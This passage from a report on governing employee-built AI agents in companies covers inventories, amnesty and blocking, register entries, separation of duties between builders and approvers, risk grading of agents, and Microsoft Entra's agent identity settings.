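EMA found that 47% lacked an automated, centralized inventory of all their agents. That figure would include a company that kept an accurate list in a spreadsheet, because the list isn't automated.

Vendors paid for or produced all of these figures. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, sponsored EMA's survey. Token Security and Aembit financed the Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys and helped write the questions. The answers may still be accurate, and several of the reports describe their samples properly. Such surveys can show that a problem occurs in many organizations, and they are useful for comparing answers from the same people. In EMA's sample, for example, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access required for their task.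 The figures can't show how common a problem is among organizations in general, because the respondents were mostly technology staff at firms already interested in agents, and the scans covered vendors' own customers. The surveys also leave out any agents that nobody has noticed.

### Amnesty or blocking

The people who build shadow agents know the most about them, but many have reasons to keep quiet. In the 2025 survey cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. To encourage disclosure, an organization can offer an amnesty, a period in which employees can declare an agent without punishment.

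Employers seem to rely more on other measures. THE Journal's *Survey* (2026) covers a separate Veeam poll of 600 senior executives on their response to shadow AI, a term that includes chatbots as well as agents. The most common response was general AI training, at 57%, while 29% asked staff to report colleagues who used shadow AI and only 25% provided approved tools for all employees. Asking staff to report one another is likely to work against an amnesty for unregistered agents, because it treats having one as an offense. KPMG argues that rigid provisioning and excessive security rules push employees towards shadow AI.

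Blocking unregistered agents doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. TechInformed reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to maintain a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. Builders then have a strong incentive to register useful agents, which would otherwise stop working. But a company that starts blocking before it has a good registry may shut down an agent that payroll depends on. It also can't block an agent it can't distinguish from the user without blocking the user too. Canale and Soulis add that blocking without visibility drives people towards channels that are harder to see. Agent Detector, the tool they tested, instead shows the user a notice about company policy that the user must acknowledge. They tested how well it detects agents, but not whether the notice leads employees to declare them.

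No trial seems to have compared the two approaches, but they work well in sequence. A company can accept declarations until an announced date, then deny access to unregistered agents. The amnesty should protect the employee but not the agent's permissions. If the clerk declares an agent that can edit suppliers' bank details, somebody should remove that permission the same day. If she built it to favor her brother's company, the amnesty shouldn't cover the fraud. The company also has to review declared agents quickly, or other builders will conclude that declaring an agent means losing it for months.

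A single campaign isn't enough, because agents can create scripts and other agents that nobody has approved either. Canale and Soulis model this with invented numbers. If existing unapproved tools generate 10% more each month and the company retires 5%, their number grows exponentially. If the company retires 15%, the number levels off, but at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast agents' creations multiply, so the model supports only the conclusion that searching has to continue. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a design for automating the search. Its software regularly compares records of AI activity with the register, creates an entry marked as pending review for each unlisted system, and prompts an administrator to assign an owner.

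### What a register entry needs

An entry should let someone who has never heard of the agent judge whether it is still acceptable, and stop it if it isn't. For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the register needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Its account name and its number on the building platform | To match lists and avoid counting the agent twice |
| Purpose | Compares quotations and orders parts for less than $5,000 | To judge whether its permissions are excessive |
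| Builder | The clerk | Configured the agent and can explain it |
| Owner | An administrator in IT | Can change its configuration or credentials and switch it off |
| Sponsor | The head of purchasing | Answers for its business purpose and whether it should continue to exist |
| Approver | A manager in another department | Decided that it could go live, and is neither its builder nor its sponsor |
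| Permissions | Reads the mailbox with the clerk's access; places orders with its own | To show what it can do through each connection, and as whom |
| Credentials | Which keys it uses and where they are stored, but never the keys themselves | To cancel all of them in an emergency |
| Approved version | Version 3 of its instructions, model, tools and trigger | To detect changes made since the approval |
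| Expiry date | One year after approval | To force a decision about whether it should continue |
| Last use | Yesterday | To identify agents that nobody needs |
| How it was found | The clerk declared it | To learn which discovery methods work |

The four roles are different, and an entry with a single "contact" field doesn't show whether one person holds all of them. If the clerk resigns, the company needs to know immediately who can switch the agent off and who can decide whether to keep it. Listing a deputy or job title beside each person's name helps when several people leave at the same time.

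Recording the version the approver saw makes it possible to tell when the approval no longer covers the agent. The clerk could raise the spending limit from $5,000 to $50,000 by editing one line of the instructions, and the agent's name, account and permissions would all stay the same.

Organizations are most likely to neglect the fields about an agent's retirement. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of organizations reported clear documentation of their agents' purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many of these still had live credentials. An expiry date brings such agents to someone's attention even if everyone involved in the pilot has moved on.

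When a search finds a shadow agent, the company should register it immediately but leave the approver, approved version and expiry date blank. An agent can be listed without being approved, and the blanks show which agents still need a decision. For the same reason, builders may propose the text of an entry but should not be able to fill in the approver's field.

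## Choosing which duties to separate and who holds them

Each register entry records who did what for one agent. To assign the duties involved in creating an agent, an organization needs a list of them. Most are the steps behind the clerk's publish button, but somebody also has to request the agent, answer for its purpose, look for risks and run the platform.

| Duty | What the person does | For the purchasing agent |
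|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for the agent and states its purpose | The clerk |
| Sponsorship | Answers for that purpose and for whether the agent should continue to exist | The head of purchasing |
| Building | Configures the instructions, tools and data sources | The clerk |
| Granting access | Gives the agent its permissions in each system | A finance administrator |
| Risk review | Examines the agent and its access for possible harm | A manager in another department |
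| Approval | Decides whether the agent may go live or be shared | The same manager |
| Activation | Switches on the approved version | A release manager in IT |
| Platform administration | Sets the platform's rules, assigns its roles and keeps its logs | A platform administrator in IT |

The agent's owner is not on the list because most of the owner's work comes after launch. But the owner can change the configuration and credentials, so every restriction on the builder should apply to the owner too.

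### What one person could do with two duties

The table below rates the 28 possible pairs of the eight duties. "Must" means one person with both duties could push a harmful agent through and defeat the check meant to stop it. "Should" means the organization should separate the pair unless another safeguard covers the risk, such as a platform that can switch on only the approved version. "Need not" means combining the two adds little risk. These ratings are judgments, since no standard seems to rank all the pairs for agents.

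| Pair | What one person could do unnoticed | Separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Building + approval | Approve their own mistakes or a hidden instruction | Must |
| Sponsorship + approval | Approve their own project at other departments' risk | Must |
| Request + approval | Say yes to their own request | Must |
| Building + granting access | Give their own agent any permission they control | Must |
| Building + risk review | Leave a dangerous tool out of the review | Must |
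| Building + platform administration | Turn off the approval step for their own agent | Must |
| Granting access + platform administration | Grant a permission and erase the record of it | Must |
| Approval + platform administration | Weaken the approval rules, then approve under them | Must |
| Building + activation | Switch on a version that nobody approved | Should |
| Approval + activation | Approve one version and switch on another | Should |
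| Granting access + activation | Add permissions after the review, just before launch | Should |
| Sponsorship + activation | Start the agent before the approver has decided | Should |
| Activation + platform administration | Bypass the release procedure for a favored agent | Should |
| Sponsorship + building | Keep a pointless agent because they enjoy working on it | Should |
| Sponsorship + granting access | Give their own project more access than it needs | Should |
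| Request + granting access | Grant more than the request mentions | Should |
| Granting access + risk review | Judge their own grant harmless | Should |
| Granting access + approval | Choose broad access and approve it | Should |
| Sponsorship + risk review | Play down the risks to other departments | Should |
| Request + risk review | Play down the risks of something they want | Should |
| Sponsorship + platform administration | Exempt their own agent from an expiry date | Should |
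| Risk review + platform administration | Vouch for settings that they chose | Should |
| Request + sponsorship | Very little, since others still judge the purpose | Need not |
| Request + building | Very little, since others still review the agent | Need not |
| Request + activation | Start an approved agent earlier than planned | Need not |
| Request + platform administration | Little, if someone else builds the agent | Need not |
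| Risk review + approval | Approve without looking properly | Need not |
| Risk review + activation | Start an agent too early, with nothing to gain from it | Need not |

The rating for risk review and approval is the most debatable. One careful person can do both for an ordinary agent, but a bank might reasonably want two people for an agent that deals with its customers.

Some identity governance software can treat "must" and "should" differently. *Segregation of Duties*, Evolveum's documentation for midPoint, explains that when two roles conflict, an administrator can either forbid anyone to hold both or require an extra approval.

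A conflict can also be impossible to see by checking one system at a time. The clerk might be a builder on the agent platform and still have the right to grant access in the finance system because of an old project. NIST notes that violations can span systems and tells organizations to consider all their systems together, so somebody has to combine the lists of roles before checking for conflicts.

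### Stating the rules exactly

In role-based access control, an organization attaches permissions to roles, such as "builder", and assigns people to the roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, define a static rule for such systems with a set of roles R and a number n of at least 2:

for every user u: |roles(u) ∩ R| < n

Under this rule, nobody may hold n or more of the roles in a set R. The paper's example is a company where no one may hold three of the four purchasing roles. A limit of three would be too loose for the purchasing agent, because if R contained builder, access granter and approver, the clerk could still build the agent and approve it. Setting n = 2 for the set {builder, approver, platform administrator}, and again for {builder, access granter, platform administrator}, covers five of the eight "must" pairs. The count has to include inherited roles,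 because a head of IT may automatically receive every role that the IT staff hold.

The static rule also prevents a builder from approving agents that the builder had nothing to do with. In a company where most employees build agents, few people would be left to approve them. A per-agent rule avoids this:

for every agent a: approver(a) ∉ {builder(a), sponsor(a)}

The person who approves an agent may not be its builder or its sponsor. Neither the clerk nor the head of purchasing can approve the purchasing agent, but either could approve one for payroll. If someone else requested the agent, the organization should exclude that person too.

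To apply this rule, the platform has to record who did what for each agent. In an example from Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007), Bob places an order, loses his permission to order goods and then receives permission to authorize payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can pay for his own order. Without a record of past actions, the clerk could similarly build an agent, move to a job with the approver role and approve the agent. The static rule allows this, but the per-agent rule forbids it. Li and colleagues also criticize rules that only stop a person from using two roles in the same session, since the person can sign out and back in with the other role.

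*ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may use, applies a similar rule to each version of a document: its author can't publish it. The server enforces the rule, so a user can't bypass it by modifying the app. Likewise, if the IT administrator who owns the purchasing agent rewrites its instructions, the rule should treat him as a builder of the new version.

Neither rule sets a minimum number of participants. Li and colleagues do this with a policy that names the n permissions needed for a sensitive task and the smallest number of people, k, who may hold all of them between them:

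for any k − 1 users: their combined permissions do not include all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

They apply it to Clark and Wilson's purchase, with one permission for each of four steps, and require at least three people to complete it. In one arrangement, Alice can record deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can complete the purchase alone, but the two of them can complete it without a third person, so the arrangement fails.

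For the purchasing agent, the four permissions might be building, granting access, approving and activating, again with k = 3. If the clerk can build and activate while a finance manager can grant access and approve, two people can complete all four steps, which violates the policy. If instead the clerk can build and approve, one colleague can grant access and another can activate, the arrangement satisfies k = 3, but the clerk can still approve her own agent. The company therefore needs a second policy that requires two people for building and approving, just as Li and colleagues add one for ordering and paying. The company should also count anything a person can do through an agent among that person's permissions.

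Li and colleagues prove that checking such policies is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. The checker may have to search for a group of k − 1 people whose permissions together cover the whole list. This is rarely an obstacle for creating agents, because the work grows exponentially only with k. In a company of 1,000 people, k = 2 means checking 1,000 individuals and k = 3 means checking 499,500 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. With k = 6, it would mean checking about 8 trillion groups of five.

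Role exclusions, such as "no builder may be an approver", are much easier to check because each concerns one person's roles. But proving that a set of exclusions enforces the policy is also coNP-complete, even if every exclusion is a simple pair and the policy requires only two people. A company can obey all its exclusions and still violate the policy, for example if a single "agent specialist" role includes building, granting access and approving. When k is small, it is safer to list what each person can do and check the policy directly.

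### Role schemes that organizations can copy

FSI-AgentGov is a framework for US financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools. It is published on a personal GitHub site and has no regulatory authority. Its *Control 2.8* separates five roles: developers create agents, reviewers review them, approvers approve them, release managers deploy them and platform administrators configure the platform. The control requires no separation for personal agents. For a team's agent, it requires an approver other than the creator. For an enterprise agent, it requires four different people to create, review, approve and deploy it.

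The framework's *Portal Walkthrough* also divides control over who gets each role. The AI governance lead controls the developer and reviewer groups, and the compliance officer controls the approver and release manager groups. A governance lead who wanted to make a friendly developer an approver would need the compliance officer's help.

The framework's approval workflow is less convincing. It rejects a submission if the submitter is an approver or one of the agent's developers. Taken literally, this prevents the normal case, in which a developer submits an agent for somebody else to approve, so a firm should test the condition before copying it. Platform administrators also co-own the workflow and could change its rules. The framework reduces that risk by granting their rights for at most an hour at a time, with another person's approval.

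*Control 2.8* warns that group-based restrictions may not apply to service principals, the accounts programs use to sign in. A builder who controls such an account might be able to deploy an agent without being a release manager. The framework recommends listing these accounts separately and reviewing their permissions every quarter.

*RACI Matrix*, a December 2025 draft of the framework's responsibilities, puts the business owner who requested an agent on the committee that gives final approval to enterprise agents. The requester can help the committee by explaining the agent, but should leave the decision to the other members.

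The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a simpler division at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore. The firm's application uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms the business need and remains accountable, and so is a sponsor in the sense used here. A technology risk team assesses the risks, an in-house unit called AI Factory builds and monitors the application, and users check its drafts. The reviewers are independent of the builders, but the description doesn't identify anyone who decides whether the application may go live.

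Both schemes are weak on the duty of granting access, although excessive access caused much of the harm in the known cases. The role matrix in *Control 2.8* has no column for this duty, and PwC Singapore's risk team only advises on access rights. An organization that copies either scheme should add someone responsible for each connected system who can refuse a permission.

### Why an owner and a sponsor are not enough

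Microsoft's Entra has the same owner and sponsor roles as the register. A sponsor can request access for the agent and disable it, but can't change its settings. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, while an owner is optional. The split is useful because the head of purchasing, as sponsor, can stop the agent without being able to reconfigure it.

However, one employee can hold both roles. If an ordinary user creates an agent through an application and nobody names a sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. Microsoft adds that creators often sponsor unpublished agents, and they can be owners as well. The clerk could therefore build, own and sponsor her agent, and the record would still look complete.

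Naming different people as owner and sponsor doesn't solve the problem, because owners can appoint and remove sponsors. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an owner can do this without being an administrator of the whole system. Suppose the clerk owns the agent and the head of purchasing sponsors it. If the head of purchasing disables the agent, the clerk can enable it again, remove him as sponsor and appoint a friend or herself. Sponsors can also change who the sponsors are, but the rights Microsoft lists for them don't include appointing owners.

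A group can also be a sponsor, which gives each member a sponsor's rights. If the sponsor is a group of everyone in purchasing, the clerk has those rights even though the record doesn't name her. Anyone who checks the per-agent rule therefore has to look up the group's members.

A company needs a separate approver even if the agent's owner and sponsor are independent, because neither role exists to decide whether the agent may go live. It should also require the owner and sponsor to be different people, and notify the approver whenever the sponsor changes.

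### Small organizations

*RACI Matrix* allows smaller institutions to give one person several roles if they keep "adequate segregation of duties for critical controls", but it doesn't list those controls. Following every "must" and "should" in the conflict table takes six people for the eight duties, or seven if the owner isn't the builder. Every "need not" pair includes either the request or the risk review, so at most two people can hold more than one duty.

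Three people are enough if the company separates only the "must" pairs. The clerk can request, sponsor and build the agent. The finance manager can grant its access, review its risks and approve it. An IT administrator can run the platform and switch the agent on. Two people aren't enough, because building the agent, approving it and running the platform must each be done by a different person. A business with only a director and a clerk could ask its outside IT provider to run the platform.

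This arrangement leaves several "should" pairs combined, so the company needs to check the work afterward. COSO, the committee behind a widely used internal control framework, recognizes that smaller entities may have too few employees to separate duties and suggests that managers compensate by reviewing reports of detailed transactions. Posner, summarizing COSO's guidance for smaller companies, adds that managers can compare selected transactions with supporting documents and oversee stock counts. FM magazine's *5 steps to strengthen internal controls at small businesses and not-for-profits* also recommends reviewing the access logs of IT systems.

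For the purchasing agent, someone who neither built nor approved it could check a sample of its orders each week against the quotations and deliveries. The reviewer needs a log that neither the clerk nor the finance manager can edit. This check suits cases where one person grants the agent access, reviews its risks and approves it, because the check can reveal permissions that the agent uses but doesn't need.

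Log review finds problems only after they happen. If the purchasing agent places 20 orders a day at just under $5,000 each, it can spend almost $500,000 in the five working days between reviews. A daily limit of $20,000 in the finance system would reduce that to $100,000. COSO's advice wasn't written for software that works this fast, so a small company should set such a limit before relying on a weekly review.

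Delayed activation helps when the builder also switches the agent on. The platform can notify the director and wait two working days before the agent starts, so the director has time to compare the new version with the approved one. The delay doesn't help if nobody reads the notice, so the notice should require a reply for any agent that can spend money or delete data.

If the only person who could approve an agent also built it, the company should find an outside approver, perhaps its accountant, a board member or its IT provider. Outside approval is the best substitute for separating a "must" pair, because the outsider can refuse before any harm occurs. The outsider will know less about the business, so the builder has to show exactly what the agent can do in each system. The builder also shouldn't decide whether to renew the outsider's contract.

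A small company that uses a second AI agent as the missing reviewer should not count it as a person under any of the rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that splitting an action and its review between separate AI agents offers weaker guarantees than splitting them between separate humans. The two agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake, and the clerk may control both. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another. An AI reviewer can still help by listing an agent's permissions or flagging changes since the last version.

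## Deciding how much approval each kind of agent needs

Separating every duty takes at least six people per agent, and few organizations would assign that many people to an agent that answers questions about the canteen menu. Many therefore grade agents by risk, so that low-risk agents go live without a review and high-risk ones need approval from several people. This saves a lot of work, but the organization has to grade each agent before anyone has examined it.

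### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose a company's employees request 400 new agents a month, and two reviewers spend 30 minutes each on every request:

400 requests × 2 reviewers × 0.5 hours = 400 hours

Reviewing 400 requests a month at one hour each takes 400 hours. At 160 working hours a month, that is a full-time job for two and a half people. If 80% of the requests need no review, the reviewers see only 80 and work 80 hours, half of one person's job.

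These numbers are invented, and real ones can be much larger. When the US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, introduced a tool for building agents, users made more than 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google, which makes the tool, sponsored that text. If each agent took an hour to review, that week's agents would have occupied more than 20 full-time reviewers for a year.

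Builders also have to wait for approval. The timetable in *RACI Matrix*, the draft for financial firms, schedules committee approval of an enterprise agent for the tenth day after the request and allows another 12 days for building, testing and final sign-off.

Reviewing harmless agents can also make the other reviews worse, because someone who has approved 50 canteen agents will probably read the next request less carefully. The bank associations BPI and IIB made a similar argument in response to draft advice on AI that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published in 2026. They warned that inflexible checklists would slow adoption and divert risk staff from critical areas. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but the point about staff is plausible.

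### The features that should decide the grade

Six features cover most of what makes an agent dangerous.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | Finds and summarizes information | Changes records, sends messages or spends money |
| Sensitivity of data | Documents that all staff may read | Salaries, customers' details, trade secrets |
| Whose access it uses | That of the person asking | Its own or its builder's |
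| Number of users | The builder alone | The whole company or its customers |
| Outside content | None | Emails, files and web pages from strangers |
| Reversibility | Writes a draft that someone can discard | Makes a payment or deletes data |

People can easily misjudge whose access an agent uses. Microsoft's *Administering and Governing Agents* explains that agents in SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents, can by default open only what the current user can open. If an agent uses its builder's access instead, a payroll clerk who builds one and shares it with colleagues could let them see one another's salaries. The sorting question should therefore be whose permissions apply when somebody else uses the agent.

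Even an agent limited to its user's own access can have too much if that user can approve payments. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Governance for Public Sector* lets builders approve low-risk agents themselves, but requires IT or security to approve any agent that acts on behalf of users or reads restricted data.

Organizations can consider reversibility when setting approval requirements for single actions as well as for whole agents. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB's draft proposes human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. JPMorgan Chase's response to that draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests prohibiting some actions and requiring one or two people to authorize others, depending partly on whether the actions can be undone.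 If someone must confirm each of the purchasing agent's orders, a mistake in approving the agent does less harm. But people can start to approve requests out of habit, and JPMorgan Chase recommends checking the pattern of approvals for rubber-stamping.

Scoring each feature and adding up the points can understate an agent's risk. An agent that deletes old files from a shared drive could destroy a department's archive in one bad run, yet it scores low on four of the six features because it has one user, uses that user's access, handles nothing sensitive and never sees outside content.

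A better rule lets some features decide the grade on their own. An agent that can take an irreversible action without a person's confirmation belongs in the top grade even if it has only one user, as the clerk's purchasing agent does. So does an agent that combines confidential data, outside content and any way to send information out, because prompt injection could make it leak the data. A large audience matters less without other risks, so the canteen agent is still harmless with 10,000 users.

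Each grade then needs its own approvers. In *RACI Matrix*, creators approve their own personal agents, a manager or department head approves a team's agent, and a committee approves an enterprise agent. The rule for teams needs an exception for cases where the manager also sponsors the agent.

### Microsoft's internal scheme

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company grades its employees' agents. The company considers how widely people will use an agent, what information the agent draws on and which tool the builder used. The tool largely determines the review, because each tool limits what its agents can do.

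| Building tool | What its agents can do | Sharing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Answer from SharePoint documents | By link or in a chat | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant | Answer from documents, websites and preapproved data connections | By link | None |
| Copilot Studio | Carry out tasks; some agents can only read data, others can also change it | With up to ten people, or in the company's agent catalog | Several before an agent enters the catalog |
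| Microsoft Foundry, for professional developers | Act through other software | In the catalog or as an app in Teams, the company's chat software | The same reviews as for the catalog |

The unreviewed agents are "knowledge-only", meaning they find and present information but can't change anything. Microsoft's IT department doesn't check these agents in advance, but removes one if someone complains. The company relies on its existing data controls, including labels that mark documents as public, general, confidential or highly confidential. It reasons that employees can already search these documents with Copilot, so an agent that does the same adds little risk. That reasoning holds only if the document permissions are right, since an agent can quickly find a salary file that someone left open to all staff.

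The ten-person limit applies to agents that builders share directly from Copilot Studio. Microsoft says such limits restrict an agent to a few users until reviewers have certified it. To reach the whole company through the catalog, an agent has to pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, plus one specific to the environment where its builder made it. Some agents need further review. One that helps employees with HR questions also went to European works councils, which represent staff, because it could read sensitive personal information.

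At Microsoft, professional developers must register each new agent in an internal system that scores it against company policy. Microsoft expects the agent to comply within 14 days, but doesn't explain what the agent may do in the meantime. It also says agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies change.

Microsoft tracks enablement velocity, renewal velocity, agents in compliance and time to remediation of noncompliance, but publishes no results for any of these measures. It also doesn't report how many agents failed a review, how many unreviewed agents it removed or how many agents caused harm. The measures cover speed and compliance, so even good results wouldn't show that agents were in the right grade. Microsoft wrote the account itself and sells the tools described in it. An earlier Microsoft article sets out nearly the same scheme, which suggests that the company finds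 it workable, but not necessarily that it is safe.

The scheme has a gap for agents like the clerk's. It lets a Copilot Studio agent that changes data reach ten people, but specifies reviews only for the catalog. Limiting users reduces how many people an agent can mislead, but doesn't limit how much it can spend. Taken literally, the scheme would let the clerk's agent spend money without any review, because nobody else uses it. Microsoft does say in the same guide that agents that can write data or take actions need more review, so it may have checks that the scheme omits.

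Microsoft's advice to customers, *Implement a zoned governance strategy*, closes this gap by dividing agents into three zones. Anyone may build in the lowest zone, but only private agents with read-only permissions. In the middle zone, builders whom IT has approved make agents for other teams, and IT manages the review of those agents. In the third, professional developers build the agents that the business depends on. The clerk's agent would have to leave the lowest zone once it had permission to place an order.

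### How a bank does it

BNY, a New York bank that holds assets for other institutions, also lets ordinary employees build agents, but has restricted sharing more tightly. In 2024, employees could build agents on Eliza, the bank's internal platform, after passing a two-hour session on handling data safely and checking the AI's answers, according to Fortune's *How BNY's new AI tool Eliza is minting an army* (2024). OpenAI (2025) reports in a customer story about the bank that 20,000 employees were building agents by December 2025.

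At first BNY allowed only private agents. Later it let certain teams and roles share theirs with up to ten colleagues. Microsoft sets the same limit, and neither company explains why it chose ten. At BNY, however, employees outside those teams and roles can't share agents at all.

For wider use, a data use review board considers new proposals, a release board reviews them again before they go into production, and a senior council evaluates those that are unusual or could have a large impact. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* describes a flowchart at the bank's headquarters with 16 steps between an idea and a working agent. At the time of OpenAI's account, BNY had more than 125 AI tools in production, or roughly one for every 160 employees building agents. The ratio isn't an acceptance rate, since many builders may never have wanted to release anything.

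BNY treats its most capable agents more like staff. By May 2026 it had nearly 140 "digital employees", each with login credentials and a human supervisor, according to WindPress' *Banking on change* (2026). The first one for payments only corrected the address and country code on a cross-border payment, then submitted the payment for a person to review. The bank gave it less scope than the technology allowed so that its work would be easier to audit. Narrowing an agent's task can lower its risk before anyone reviews its work.

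The evidence about BNY has the same weakness as Microsoft's. OpenAI and Microsoft both supply the bank with technology, so they have reason to present it as a success, and neither reports how often the bank's reviews failed.

### Gates or self-service

Some organizations would rather require approval for every agent. The main argument against this is that strict approval requirements drive people to tools that are harder to see. Microsoft warns in *Disable agent identities in your tenant* that if an organization blocks agent identities, teams might build agents on generic application accounts instead, which administrators would find harder to distinguish from other software. That warning concerns a complete block, though. An approval process that takes a day might not have the same effect, but one that takes three weeks is more likely to. Microsoft also cautions that app blocking and firewall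 rules, which work against other unapproved software, don't necessarily stop AI tools that run in a browser or on a personal device.

Microsoft benefits when more employees build agents. Nobody seems to have measured how many builders bypass a required approval, but fewer probably do where the company's systems block unregistered agents.

Defenders of gates reply that many small risks add up. In the example above, 320 agents go live without review each month, or 3,840 a year. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of ever causing a serious problem, a year's agents will cause about four. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* adds that even agents that only give advice can influence an insurer's decisions about capital and reserves. The data exposure at Meta also began with an agent's advice.

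A low-risk agent can also become dangerous without anybody noticing. The clerk might start with an agent that only compares quotations, which needs no review, and connect it to the finance system a month later. IBM warns that agents can move into higher risk tiers after sign-off as they work with new data and tools. This is a good objection to self-service, but it also weakens the case for requiring approval for every new agent, because a reviewer would have found nothing to object to in the original quotation agent.

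Microsoft's practice of grading agents by the tool used to build them helps here. SharePoint's agent builder doesn't let users add actions, so the clerk would have to rebuild her agent in another tool, where different rules apply. In a tool that does allow actions, the platform has to detect the new connection and send the agent for review. Self-service is therefore reasonable when the platform enforces the limits that make an agent low-risk, but much harder to defend when the only safeguard is the builder's promise to keep the agent harmless.

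### Risky agents in the wrong grade

Suppose that 60 of the 400 monthly requests are for risky agents. The sorting questions send 80 requests to review, including 54 of the risky ones, and let the other 320 through. Six risky agents, or one in ten, go unreviewed each month, which adds up to 72 a year. Anyone who inspects only the unreviewed group will think the sorting is excellent, because less than 2% of that group is risky.

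If the two reviewers together recognize 80% of the risky agents they see, they would stop 48 a month by reviewing all 400 requests and about 43 by reviewing only the 80. The extra 320 hours would stop about five more agents, at roughly 67 hours each. That time is worth spending if one of the five could empty a bank account, but not if the worst any of them could do is email the wrong colleague.

The comparison changes if the company has only 80 hours to spend. Each reviewer would then have six minutes per request instead of 30. Grading stops more risky agents when:

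share of risky agents sent to review × share recognized in 30 minutes > share recognized in 6 minutes

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so reviewing everything would be better only if hurried reviewers still recognized more than 72% of the risky agents. If the questions sent only half of the risky agents to review, the left side would drop to 0.40, and a quick look at every request could easily be better.

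No organization seems to have published how often its sorting questions assign an agent the wrong level of approval. The error rate probably depends a good deal on who answers them. In Microsoft's framework for public bodies, the builder states the agent's purpose, audience and sensitivity. Builders may want to avoid a review, and honest ones can be wrong, as PocketOS was about its token. The platform can detect some of the answers, such as whether an agent has a connection that writes data, whose access it uses and how many people can open it. Builders should answer only what the platform can't detect, and an answer of "don't know" should send the request to review.

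A company can estimate how many risky agents it lets through without review by checking a random sample of the unreviewed agents. Checking 16 of the 320 each month takes 16 hours. If six in every 320 are risky, the sample should include three or four of them over a year. Finding none among the 192 checked that year would be only mildly reassuring, because that result is still compatible with about five risky agents a month. The company can learn more from the same hours by also checking the unreviewed agents with the most users or the newest connections, though it should keep those results separate from the random sample.

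## Restricting who can create agents on the main platforms

To enforce its approval rules, an organization must configure settings that limit what a builder can do. This takes some care in Microsoft Entra, because creating one agent involves several objects and roles, and since November 2026 any user has been able to start the process by default.

### Three objects behind one Entra agent

Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that handles agents' accounts, divides an agent's identity among three objects:

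- The blueprint is the template for individual agent identities, and it holds the credentials with which they sign in.
- The blueprint principal is the blueprint's account in one organization's tenant. It creates agent identities there and can later change or delete them.
- The agent identity is the account of a single agent, and it holds that agent's permissions.

An agent identity has no password of its own. When the purchasing agent starts a run, its software signs in with the blueprint's credential and receives a temporary token that works only for that agent's identity. The software then exchanges this token for one that the mail system accepts. Compass Security (2026), a security testing firm, notes that a thief who obtains the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any agent made from that blueprint.

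Microsoft promotes its shared agent template, called a blueprint, as a convenience. An organization can approve a blueprint once, and every agent made from it inherits its settings. Disabling the blueprint shuts down all of those agents. One approval is enough only if somebody has examined the blueprint and its owner doesn't change it afterwards.

Blueprints enter a tenant in several ways. A developer can create one in Entra's admin center or with command-line tools, and a program can create one through Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives software access to Microsoft's services. Copilot Studio and other Microsoft products also add their own. An employee can bring one in by accident when she first signs in to another company's agent. Entra may show her a consent page, and if she accepts, that company's blueprint principal is added to the tenant.

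Each blueprint principal can then create agent identities itself. Microsoft grants this permission automatically, and an administrator can't revoke it. To stop a principal from creating identities, an administrator has to disable it or remove it from the tenant. Each principal can have up to 250 identities, so a clerk who accepts a consent page to try a note-taking agent may have let in an account that can create 250 others.

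### Who can take each step

Microsoft's documentation gives the steps to different people:

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Create a blueprint | Any user by default; if the company has turned this off, Agent ID Developers and Agent ID Administrators |
| Add a password or certificate to the blueprint | An Agent ID Administrator |
| Create an agent identity from the blueprint | The blueprint's owner, an Agent ID Developer, an Agent ID Administrator or an AI Administrator |
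| Give the identity its own permissions in Microsoft Graph | A Privileged Role Administrator |
| Disable the agent identity | Its owner, its sponsor or an Agent ID Administrator |

The first row is new. Until November 2026, only administrators and Agent ID Developers could create blueprints. Then Microsoft added a setting called "Users can create agent blueprints", which is on unless an administrator turns it off. According to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026), the change took effect from November 4, and Microsoft planned to finish the rollout by the end of the month. Some tenants may have had it earlier, since Carius reports in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint* that a user in at least one tenant could already create an agent on October 28.

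Microsoft announced on October 13 that it would allow users to create agent blueprints, giving administrators about three weeks to opt out. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, appreciates having the control but finds it "absolutely not OK" that Microsoft turns the setting on by default. Carius expects most companies won't want to let users create blueprints at first.

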